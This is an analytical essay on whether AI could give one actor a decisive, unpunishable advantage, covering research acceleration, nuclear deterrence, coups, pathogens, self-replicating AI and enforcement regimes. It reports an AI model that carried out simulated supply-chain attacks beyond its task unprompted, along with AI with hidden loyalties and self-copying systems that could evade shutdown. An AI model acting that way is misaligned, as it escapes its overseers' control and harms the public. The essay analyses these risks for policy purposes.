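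If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, progress could accelerate without any new chips. Whether it keeps accelerating depends on how quickly discoveries get harder to make. One measure is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

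Accelerating AI progress can make a small lead much more valuable. If two developers are on the same path, six months apart, and the pace rises smoothly to ten times its original level over a year and a half, the gap between them grows from half a year's progress at the original pace to about three and a half years' worth. But the follower is still six months behind, and will have the leader's current systems six months later. For the lead to last, the leader must use those months to hold the follower back. According to Delaney, it might do so by interfering with rivals' AI projects and building up an economic and eventually a military advantage.

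Current evidence suggests that AI does not yet speed up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply three quantities: the return to research, the response of research effort to better AI, and the response of AI capability to more efficient software. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. They put the return to research at 1 and the response of capability at 6.5, so the response of research effort must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive.

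Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's best score rose by 16 points. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to increase. The threshold is uncertain too. If the return to research were 1.9 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 8%, which the 9% estimate would exceed.

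Several bottlenecks could keep the feedback weak. Large training runs can take three months or more, and researchers may need more computing power for experiments as models grow. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A leader with superhuman programmers but ordinary engineers might gain a great deal in cyberspace but much less in weapons production.

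Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. In August 2025 a panel of experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (hardware and software combined) would triple by 2029, while expert forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. A November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

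### Can the leader keep its lead?

Even a rapid acceleration in AI research may not favour one developer for long, because methods spread. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that if organisations share improvements, research across a whole field can be self-sustaining even when no single organisation's research is. Suppose self-sustaining growth requires total feedback above 1, and each of three developers gets 0.5 from its own improvements and 0.3 from those of each of the others. The total is then 1.1. If one developer stops sharing, the total for the other two drops to 0.8, and the secretive developer gets only 0.5 from its own improvements. In this case, secrecy would protect its lead but end the acceleration that made the lead valuable.

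Rivals can also steal the leader's model weights. Delaney points out that a laggard that keeps doing so may never fall far behind, although a country with much less computing power could not make full use of them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes proponents of the opposite view, who think that beyond some point a leader could maintain or even extend its advantage indefinitely. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion.

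His argument is more persuasive for software than for anything that has to be manufactured. If AI designs a new weapon in a week but production takes three years, a follower that gets the same design six months later can have the weapon six months after the leader does. The leader gains much more time if its AI also transforms production. James Fearon, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that AI's effect on production may be what matters most militarily. Transforming production would require governments and companies to settle thousands of disputes over money, jobs and procedures, which better AI would not necessarily resolve.

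A large lead in military AI could still be decisive against a country without nuclear weapons. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he expects early users of military AI to have similar opportunities. Against a nuclear power, the leading country must also deal with retaliation.

### Attacks on a rival's nuclear forces

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, list three ways to stop a nuclear rival from retaliating. An attacker could destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry its orders, or build defences that stop whatever it launches. With the payoffs used earlier, a 2.5% chance of devastating retaliation was enough to deter an attacker with δ = 0.9, so these methods would have to work almost perfectly.

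Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a lead in AI might undermine nuclear deterrence by the mid-2030s. In his view, retaliatory forces are safe mainly because destroying them is too expensive, and AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leader. The leader could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also use smaller warheads, which would lower the death toll from millions to perhaps tens of thousands and make it easier for a government to consider an attack.

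Pimpale's own figures suggest smaller savings. At two launch companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending, and production for 31–51%. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. This is conceivable, since production includes much office work and some components are expensive mainly because of testing. But his example of a missile shield requires an even larger saving. The interceptor needed to stop a $1 million missile now costs $10 million and would have to cost $100,000, a hundredfold reduction.

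Submarines are the hardest targets. According to Winter-Levy, they patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks most radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided. He cites Tom Stefanick's judgement that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for 20 years or more. A submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If one submarine with that many warheads escaped, and interceptors had a 99% chance of stopping each warhead, there would still be an 87% chance that at least one warhead got through.

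Fearon emphasises that nobody can rehearse such an attack. It would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people working correctly together the first time. If it had 1,000 essential steps, each with a 99.99% chance of success, it would fail about 10% of the time. Spare missiles and overlapping sensors would improve those odds, but the attacker would still rely on a calculation it could not test. Lalwani similarly doubts that a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese weapon.

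Attacks on command systems look easier, but their effects may be temporary. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could knock out command posts especially quickly. Fearon replies that the victim could restore its communications, so the attacker would still have to destroy the victim's weapons or overthrow its government before that happened. States can also isolate nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now.

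A defender can also restore the threat of retaliation by dispersing its missiles, building decoys or using several means of delivery. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in large inland lakes, beyond the reach of enemy vessels. The main difficulty is time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade, and expresses doubt that anyone can identify changes that would protect existing systems against weaknesses found by AI. A defender would probably do better to develop several options than to perfect one.

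Debates about whether an attack could be perfect may understate how much small improvements in an attacker's odds matter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike by adding the attack's cost to the expected damage from retaliation, then dividing by the chance of success. If the attack costs 10 and retaliation would do damage worth 1,000, the prize must be worth about 122 at a 90% chance of success, but only about 20 at 99%. The paper assumes that the threat of retaliation stops protecting a country once a rival has human-level AI, because the rival would then dominate completely. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive, the formula would still apply, and fear of retaliation would still restrain the side leading in AI.

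There is fairly good evidence that a much stronger country cannot simply impose its will on a nuclear-armed one. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and North Korea has 7% of the American population, yet the United States cannot safely invade either. Fearon compares conventional conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Economic growth from AI would make a country stronger in a conventional conflict, but not necessarily more willing to risk nuclear war.

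Pimpale has the stronger case about the period before such an attack became possible, when a rival that saw the satellites and interceptors going up might enlarge its arsenal or prepare to launch at the first warning. Fearon also thinks the main danger is mutual fear during a crisis rather than a planned first strike. On present evidence, AI is more likely to make nuclear crises dangerous than to let anyone win a nuclear war safely, but a very large lead could change that.

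### Seizing power within a state

Nuclear weapons don't protect a country from its own leaders. Seizing a government normally requires help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse or expose the plot. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, that chance rises to about 82%.

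Chan and colleagues expect that automating important state functions could reduce the human cooperation needed to seize power. They also worry that people with secret access to the best systems might use them to influence key decision-makers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, whom Fearon cites, describe leaders whose AI workforce is loyal to them alone or has hidden loyalties that are hard to detect. Anyone who succeeded in seizing power would control the courts and police that should have punished them. Foreign governments could still impose sanctions, but they would usually have less at stake than the country's own citizens.

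Direct evidence is thin. Armed forces are buying AI, and Patell and Guest mention American military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. But buying AI tools is far from replacing an army. Fearon also considers it fanciful that AI could persuade huge majorities of any opinion its owner chose, and expects propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could rule by mass persuasion, but a plotter who controlled enough automated force would not need majority support.

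The danger therefore depends on how far governments automate coercion and administration, and on who can give the systems orders. Slow adoption would leave time to notice the problem. Cunningham and colleagues mention that rapid progress could instead give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they might use to capture institutions before the rest of society caught up. In that case even a short lead could have lasting effects.

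### Having an advantage and using it

A state able to dominate its rivals might still choose not to. Winter-Levy notes that the United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines during parts of the 1960s to 1980s but did not attack. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes failure very unlikely, from an overwhelming one, which also lets the state succeed with little loss to itself. Even with a decisive advantage, the United States might lose trade with China, divert resources from its own growth and risk some of its cities if a few Chinese missiles survived.

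However, rivals have to act on what they expect. Patell and Guest list three things a rival may doubt: whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. If China put these chances at 40%, 50% and 30%, it would see a 6% chance of being dominated. In the earlier example, a covert cyberattack on American AI was worthwhile for China only if that chance was at least 25%. But once the United States clearly had a decisive advantage, only its intentions would remain in doubt, and China's estimate of being dominated would rise to 30%.

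A state's promise not to exploit an advantage is hard to believe. States normally keep their promises because they will need to deal with each other again, but a dominant state might have little need to. Its leaders could also change, or want more once they could easily take it. Reputation would still matter a little, since a government may prefer prosperity and good relations to ruling by force, but Patell and Guest doubt that this alone would be enough.

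Spending money to show goodwill doesn't help much either. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a restrained government and 50 to an aggressive one, because the aggressive one would also keep its chance to dominate. Both would give up 8 to reassure a rival, so the rival would learn nothing about their intentions. Only the aggressive government would give up 20. A rival could therefore learn more from an arrangement that made the government lose something each time it abused its power, as long as the loss was large enough and unavoidable.

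### Engineered pathogens

A contagious pathogen could cause uncontainable harm because each infection can lead to others. If each case causes 1.5 more on average, a single infection leads to about 58 new cases in the tenth round. If countermeasures reduce the average to 0.8, the outbreak ends after about five cases in all. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines, but Chan and colleagues point out that viruses spread by themselves, while people have to make vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time.

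The most direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology is a randomised trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026. Participants given AI models from mid-2025 did not differ significantly on the main outcome from those without AI. This is reassuring about those models, but a trial of that size can easily miss a real effect. If AI doubled the true success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 153 participants split evenly would find no significant difference more than half the time. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models, which are considerably more capable.

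Anthropic's assessment of a newer model is less reassuring. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, but wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic was assessing its own product, though admitting that the product could help attackers hardly serves the company's interests.

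These findings are compatible because the trial tested beginners, while Anthropic's warning is about groups that already have money and expertise. On this evidence, AI currently helps capable organisations more than untrained people acting alone. This matters for deterrence because a well-resourced group is more likely to be a state, or to depend on one, and so to have something to lose.

The possible harm is also uncertain. Fearon cites a 2025 review in which Wheeler found that experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. But Fearon has no doubt that if AI let everyone make a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He is somewhat less worried about states, partly because they can deter one another.

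### Software that spreads

Software can also copy itself, and an AI system that did so might adapt to attempts to remove it. Chan and colleagues worry that future systems could keep running outside their developers' computers and form networks that are hard to shut down. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not set up a lasting network of copies.

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tests the abilities an AI would need to replicate itself, using 20 kinds of task. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of them when given ten attempts at each task. The institute concluded that the models it tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they could do many parts of the process and were improving quickly. That conclusion may be out of date, because Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on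 the Epoch index.

In September 2026 the institute reported on simulated supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people then install. An early version of GPT-6 Astra carried out such an attack on targets outside its assigned task, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off and the attacks were entirely simulated, so these figures do not measure how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. They are good evidence that Astra is more able and more inclined than Sol to carry out the attack under those conditions.

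A supply-chain attack can reach many computers without any AI system copying itself, but it is easier to contain than a pandemic. Developers can withdraw the infected software and send a correction to users worldwide within hours, although some users will be slow to install it. Chan and colleagues think cyber attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI. Self-copying AI faces a further obstacle because the largest models need specialised chips, mostly in data centres that people can switch off. This protection would weaken if capable models could run on ordinary computers, or if an AI system could keep finding new machines faster than defenders cleared them.

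### Who expects to profit and who shares the loss

People who seek a lasting advantage expect to be better off if they succeed, but someone who releases a pathogen or an uncontrollable program may suffer along with everyone else. The risk of harming itself can deter a government even if nobody could trace the release, but that risk does not deter a person who wants to die and cannot prevent a laboratory accident.

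An actor that can protect itself also bears less of the shared loss. A government with a pathogen that spared its own population would have much less reason for restraint and might hope to gain from using it. Fearon doubts that such targeting would work well, because human genetic variation and immune systems are complex, but he does not rule it out.

A developer racing for a lasting advantage may also cause uncontainable harm by releasing an AI system that it wrongly expects to control. Suppose the release earns the developer 10 but has a 1% chance of causing damage worth 10,000, of which the developer would suffer 100. The developer's own expected loss is only 1, so it goes ahead, although the total expected loss is 100. A fine could correct this incentive only if the developer had enough money to pay for the damage and a government survived that could still collect it.

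The table sorts the uses based on current evidence. "Established" means that evidence or broad agreement supports the verdict, "disputed" means that informed analysts disagree about it, and "speculative" means that it depends on abilities nobody has yet demonstrated.

| Use of AI | Gain beyond any penalty? | Punisher disabled? | Harm impossible to stop? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
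| Theft of commercial secrets | Seldom | No | Permanent but limited | Small violation: established |
| Self-sustaining acceleration of AI research | Possibly | Not by itself | Only if people lose control | Soon possible: disputed |
| Turning a small research lead into a lasting one | Possibly | Only if the lead is used against rivals | Only if people lose control | Decisive: speculative |
| Destroying all of a rival's nuclear forces | Probably | Yes | Deaths are permanent | Decisive if it works: established. Feasible with AI: disputed |
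| Disabling nuclear command systems alone | Seldom | Temporarily | Usually not | Decisive: speculative |
| Seizing power within a state | Yes, for the plotters | At home, but not abroad | Hard to reverse | Decisive with AI: speculative |
| Helping someone make a contagious pathogen | Rarely | Usually not | Yes, if it spreads widely | Uncontainable: established. Substantial help from AI: disputed |
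| Supply-chain attack on software | Seldom | No | Usually can be contained | Possible in simulation: established |
| AI that copies itself beyond human control | Perhaps for nobody | Possibly | Possibly | Uncontainable: speculative |

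## Restraining an act before it is complete

Most decisive acts take preparation. A state that wants to sink a rival's missile submarines has to find them first, and a developer that wants to train a forbidden AI model needs thousands of chips and the electricity to run them. During these preparations, the other side can still punish the violator through courts, trade or military force, and the violator still has something to lose. Threatening to punish the preparations may therefore work even when threatening to punish the completed act would not.

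### Penalties on preparation

Suppose A needs three steps, one per period, to prepare an act that will be worth 100 to it and that nobody can punish afterwards. A still earns the compliance payoff of 3 per period while it prepares. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the plan is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + 0.729 × 100, or about 81, if B never notices, compared with 30 for complying forever.

Suppose B notices each step with probability q. On noticing one, B stops the project and ends cooperation for good, which leaves A with 1 per period. A's total is 12 if B first notices the project at step one, 13.8 at step two and 15.4 at step three. The table shows how large q must be for A to prefer complying.

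| Steps that B can observe | Chance of noticing each step needed to deter A |
| --- | --- |
| All three | 37% |
| The last two | 52% |
| Only the last | 78% |
| None | No threat works |

If the preparation has three visible steps, B can miss most of them and still deter an act it could never punish. But this works only because B stops the project. If B instead imposes sanctions after the first step and A carries on, A loses 2 in each of the next two periods and then collects its 100, so the plan is still worth about 78. To deter A, sanctions on preparation must either prevent it from collecting the prize or continue after the act, when B may not be around to maintain them.

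The method also fails if the early steps are lawful and common. Companies buy chips, hire researchers and build power supplies for many reasons. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, call this a dilemma for arms control, because almost all technology has some civilian use that states do not want to restrict. If B punishes an innocent A in 5% of periods because A's purchases look suspicious, compliance is worth 23.8 to A instead of 30, and the q needed to deter preparation rises from 37% to 46%.

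One remedy is to require a licence for a step that has few innocent purposes, so that taking it without one is itself a violation. Police can arrest someone for holding explosives without a permit and need not prove what the explosives were for.

### Why the first penalty should not be the heaviest

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), the economist George Stigler gave the main reason not to impose the maximum penalty at the first sign of preparation. If a thief will lose a hand for stealing five dollars, he may as well steal five thousand. Such a penalty leaves no marginal deterrence, Stigler's term for the extra penalty that discourages someone from going on to a worse offence.

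Suppose a small violation is worth 5 to a violator, a large one is worth 8, and the authorities catch half of all violators. If both offences carry the maximum penalty of 14, the expected penalty is 7. A violator then loses 2 on average from the small violation and gains 1 from the large one, so he chooses the large one. If the authorities cut the penalty for the small violation to 4, he gains 3 on average from it and chooses it instead. The lighter penalty prevents the large violation but leads to more small ones.

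A government under total embargo for building a suspicious facility similarly has little more to lose by finishing the weapon. To give it a reason to stop at each stage, sanctions should start below the maximum and end if it dismantles what it has built. This partly conflicts with the need for a heavy early penalty, especially when the steps come so quickly that B can respond only once.

### Controlling the chips

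Controlling access can work even when nobody knows who is planning a violation. AI is fairly well suited to this approach because training a leading model takes a lot of hardware that only a few factories make. According to *The Closing Window*, training may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. The largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. *The Closing Window* concludes that an effective regime would most likely have to prevent anyone from training catastrophically dangerous models.

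This advantage shrinks as methods improve. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years at the low estimate, or about 170 in one year at the high estimate. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters unless governments also restricted research.

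In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider giving each AI chip a secure processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for. In an agreement based on verification, states would use these proofs to show their compliance, and would retaliate by other means if a state stopped complying. In an agreement based on rules, the chips themselves would block forbidden work, and only a large group of member states acting together could change the rules.

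Aarne and Petrie test the stability of such agreements with a simple model. Cooperation is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it is worth nothing. A race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, which is also worth nothing. Defecting first is worth 1.5 × 0.9 times the chance of winning, which is less than the value of cooperating as long as that chance is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%.

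They also write that the agreement is stable whatever the defector's odds of winning if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning, which is two-thirds in this example. This appears to be a slip, because their own inequality gives one-third. With the lower threshold, cooperation is easier to sustain than they say. However, they also treat defeat as no better than extinction, which makes cooperation look easier to sustain than it is, as they acknowledge, because most governments would prefer domination to extinction.

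### Would a violator have only hours?

The defector's odds of success depend mainly on how long it can advance before the other side responds. Aarne and Petrie argue that if verification works in near-real time, a violator would have to complete a decisive act extremely quickly, perhaps within hours, and that this did not seem particularly plausible in April 2025.

That is a reasonable claim about how soon a rival would know of a violation on a registered chip, but it is less informative about when the rival would respond. Officials still have to decide whether the report is genuine and what to do about it. If this takes a week, the violator has that long to continue before any response. The proofs also don't cover chips that a government has hidden or whose processors it has secretly disabled.

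Aarne and Petrie propose to detect tampering in the factory by examining one finished device in a thousand. If someone has compromised 1,000 devices, these checks have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But they note that stealing a powerful model might require only one compromised device, and the chance of catching that one is 0.1%. Random checks are therefore much better at preventing a large secret training run than a theft.

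Aarne and Petrie accept that verification alone would be dangerous if a violator could win within hours, and that chips which block forbidden work would then be safer. But a state that found a way around the restrictions could do that work while its rivals' chips still blocked it. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable overall, because each side can abandon its own restrictions as soon as it detects cheating. That judgement depends on decisive acts taking longer than governments take to react.

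### A smaller prize

Agreements can also make a decisive act less attractive. In the earlier model of an attack that removes a rival for good, A attacked if δ was above 0.8. If B shares enough of its gains to raise A's compliance payoff from 3 to 4, the threshold rises to 0.87. If new technology also spreads so widely that dominance is worth 5 a period instead of 6, the threshold rises to 0.93.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country lagging in AI could offer concessions to bring the leader into an agreement. In their model, raising the leader's payoff for cooperating from 1 to 1.2 would keep it in the agreement even if defecting gave it an 88% chance of winning.

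Sharing can make other dangers worse, though. If every country has the means to build a dangerous system, nobody gains much by building one first, but more people can build one by accident or out of malice. Reducing the gain from being first does not restrain someone who wants to release a pathogen, because they are not competing for it. Sharing benefits such as medicines or income is safer in this respect than sharing the technology that produces them.

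### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, combines all these methods in Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China. Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction. Besides pausing in the mid-2030s, the two countries would prevent AI from rapidly accelerating its own development, so that superintelligence would not arrive until about 2040.

The plan starts by locating existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the project, explains that customer records and visits to large data centres could find an estimated 98.5% of them. These chips would move to sites that both countries could audit, and inspectors at the factories would ensure that new chips went there too. Other countries would accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of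 the wealth those systems produced.

Developers would also have to publish their research activity as it happened. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compares this with government auditors who visit once a month. A company could misbehave between visits, and a few auditors might mistake a dangerous experiment for harmless safety research. If logs appeared online immediately, rival companies could read them and would have a strong incentive to find fault. The monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

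The hidden 1.5% of chips is a harder problem. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that a secret programme using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends heavily on methods improving slowly. If efficiency tripled every year, the low estimate in *The Closing Window*, then in under four years the hidden chips could do as much as the whole stock could at the start. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objects that the plan does nothing to stop researchers from finding a much more efficient method. Another replies that it includes significant attempts to slow such progress, but the first reader still wants penalties for sharing new findings, which is nearly the opposite of compulsory publication.

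Kokotajlo responds to worries about secret projects by arguing that a world without an agreement would be in even more danger, because if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest data centres could do it in months. He is probably right, and this is a good reason to prefer Plan A to an open race, but it does not make the hidden cluster any less dangerous to the plan.

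### Keeping the means of punishment

Nuclear states protect their power to punish by hiding submarines. Plan A would protect it by giving each country a way to disable the other's computers. New American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. As a cruder safeguard, each country would build its new data centres abroad, within the other's reach. Kokotajlo suggests Mongolia for the American ones and Canada for the Chinese ones, because destroying them there would be less likely to start a world war than bombing data centres in Virginia.

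The plan needs this safeguard partly because it lets computing power keep growing. The project expects computing power to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase to make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On these assumptions, Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that if the agreement broke down, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040, so a violator might need only hours after all.

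Forethought doubts that either country could detect a violation and destroy the right data centres that fast. A violator might disable the shutdown codes beforehand, defend the data centres, or copy its best model elsewhere before they were destroyed. Forethought worries more that the victim would choose not to act. The violator could destroy the victim's data centres in return, and to prevent quick rebuilding, both countries might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy.

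Suppose the victim would lose 40 by destroying the computers, and 100 if it left a breakout unanswered and the breakout turned out badly. The victim should act only if it thinks the chance of a bad outcome is above 40%. If its economy comes to depend more on AI and the loss from destroying the computers rises to 70, the chance must be above 70%. If destruction would also prevent only half the harm, because the violator has already copied its model, the victim would not act.

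Kokotajlo wants destruction to be very costly, so that nobody threatens it over a tariff. For lesser disputes he expects the usual diplomatic pressure, which fits Stigler's reasoning. He concedes that governments might let a project go ahead if they thought it was probably safe. His biggest concern is that regulators will wrongly approve something dangerous.

The threat might deter even if the victim would probably not carry it out. A violator that stood to gain 50 from an unanswered breakout and lose 100 if the victim retaliated would go ahead only if it thought the chance of retaliation was below one-third. But it could lower that chance by waiting for a hesitant government or a moment when retaliation would do the most economic damage.

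Forethought's preferred alternative is to stop building chips and let methods improve slowly. A breakdown of the agreement would then be less sudden, because new factories take time to build. Kokotajlo calls this very reasonable, but points out that countries can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. Forethought's proposal seems safer if the main fear is that the agreement will collapse, because it doesn't rely on anyone being willing to wreck their own economy.

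### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further and proposes halting progress towards superintelligence. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would be enforced mainly before a dangerous model existed. States would ban training runs above a set size, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that could undermine these limits.

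MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft agreement under which states would respond to violations by settling disputes and imposing sanctions and restrictions on assets. If other methods fail, Article XII recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. A violator therefore has a reason to stop at each stage. Because states could attack one project without destroying most of the world's computers, the threat is also easier to believe than Plan A's. However, the target may retaliate, as it might against any sabotage.

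The draft acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. In the version published in July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) maintain that the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that better AI or new methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. Kokotajlo's team is only slightly more hopeful about its own proposal, Plan A, giving a 5–20% chance that governments adopt it or something like it.

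### Lawsuits or rules in advance

Within a country, lawmakers have long had to choose between acting before harm occurs and acting after it. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, while regulation requires it to take specified precautions beforehand.

According to Shavell, liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand their own risks better than regulators do, and it takes less administrative work because courts are involved only after an accident. Regulation has an advantage when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims might never sue because the harm appears late or is hard to trace. He concluded that a combination of the two is usually best.

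For ordinary AI accidents, the first two points matter a good deal, since developers know far more about their systems than any official. For uncontainable harm, the third far outweighs them. Suppose a developer worth 50 creates a 1% risk of harm worth 1,000. Society's expected loss is 10, but the developer's is only 0.5, because it can lose no more than its 50. It will not spend 2 on a precaution that removes the risk, and the threat of a larger award will not change that decision.

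Courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the AI developer or destroys the courts themselves. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes extending liability to such catastrophes by awarding punitive damages earlier, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He would also require developers to carry insurance, so that damages could be paid even if a developer lacked the money.

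Suppose a system has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $10 million of damage, and a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion. The expected loss from catastrophe is $100 million a year. Because the smaller accidents happen about once a century, a court would have to award $10 billion for each one, on top of the $10 million in compensation, to make the developer bear that loss. Weil's approach would thus give the developer a reason to prevent a catastrophe it could never pay for, by having courts punish it for a series of smaller violations.

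The difficulty is the size of the award, a thousand times the damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. At that ratio, the developer would pay $90 million in punitive damages, less than 1% of the calculated amount. Courts might be more likely to uphold the award if a statute set out the formula in advance, because developers would have fair warning.

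The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts could differ by a factor of a hundred. A developer might learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the larger risk, although Weil would award higher damages where the same precautions prevent both. Huge damages, like heavy fines, would also give companies more reason to conceal accidents. And a catastrophe may come without any smaller accident first. Weil's proposal would usefully supplement regulation, but it would be a poor substitute where the first accident could be catastrophic.

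### Rules in force by October 2026

The main current measures mostly act before harm, but few of them can stop an act in progress.

| Measure | When it acts | What backs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU duties on the most capable general-purpose models | Before harm: testing, reducing risks and securing the model | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU reports of serious incidents | After one incident, possibly before a worse one | The same fines |
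| Illinois audits of AI developers | Before harm, but only from 2028 | State law |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Before harm: internal controls and outside auditors | Nothing enforceable in law |
| Ordinary lawsuits | After harm | Damages, up to what the company can pay |

The European fines apply to a breach of the duties even if nobody has been harmed, so they penalise preparation in the sense used here. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million once a company's sales pass €500 million. At sales of €50 billion, the limit is €1.5 billion, which is enough to make careful testing worthwhile but is unlikely to deter a company that expects a lasting lead over all its competitors. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which helps with a product on sale but not with copies already outside the developer's control.

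The Illinois audits could find lasting gaps such as poor security, but not a violation that begins and ends between visits. The White House accord, which Donald Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is voluntary. An auditor may still embarrass a company into fixing a problem, and the companies will probably care about embarrassment as long as they need customers and investors. None of these measures provides the near-real-time verification that Aarne and Petrie describe, and none binds a foreign government.

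### What inspectors would see

Monitoring that catches violations early also reveals information that would help an enemy attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit weapons. A state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors in, but inspectors who check a base for forbidden weapons can also learn how to attack it.

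A numerical example illustrates their condition for a workable agreement. Suppose a secret arms programme costs a state 0.05 a period and has a 10% chance of success in each period, and success is worth 5 more than being caught. At δ = 0.9, the temptation to start is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.05, or 0.4. Suppose the agreement also saves the two sides a total of 1, which the monitoring side can offer as a reward and withdraw if it learns of cheating. Inspectors then need a 38% chance of detecting the programme in each period.

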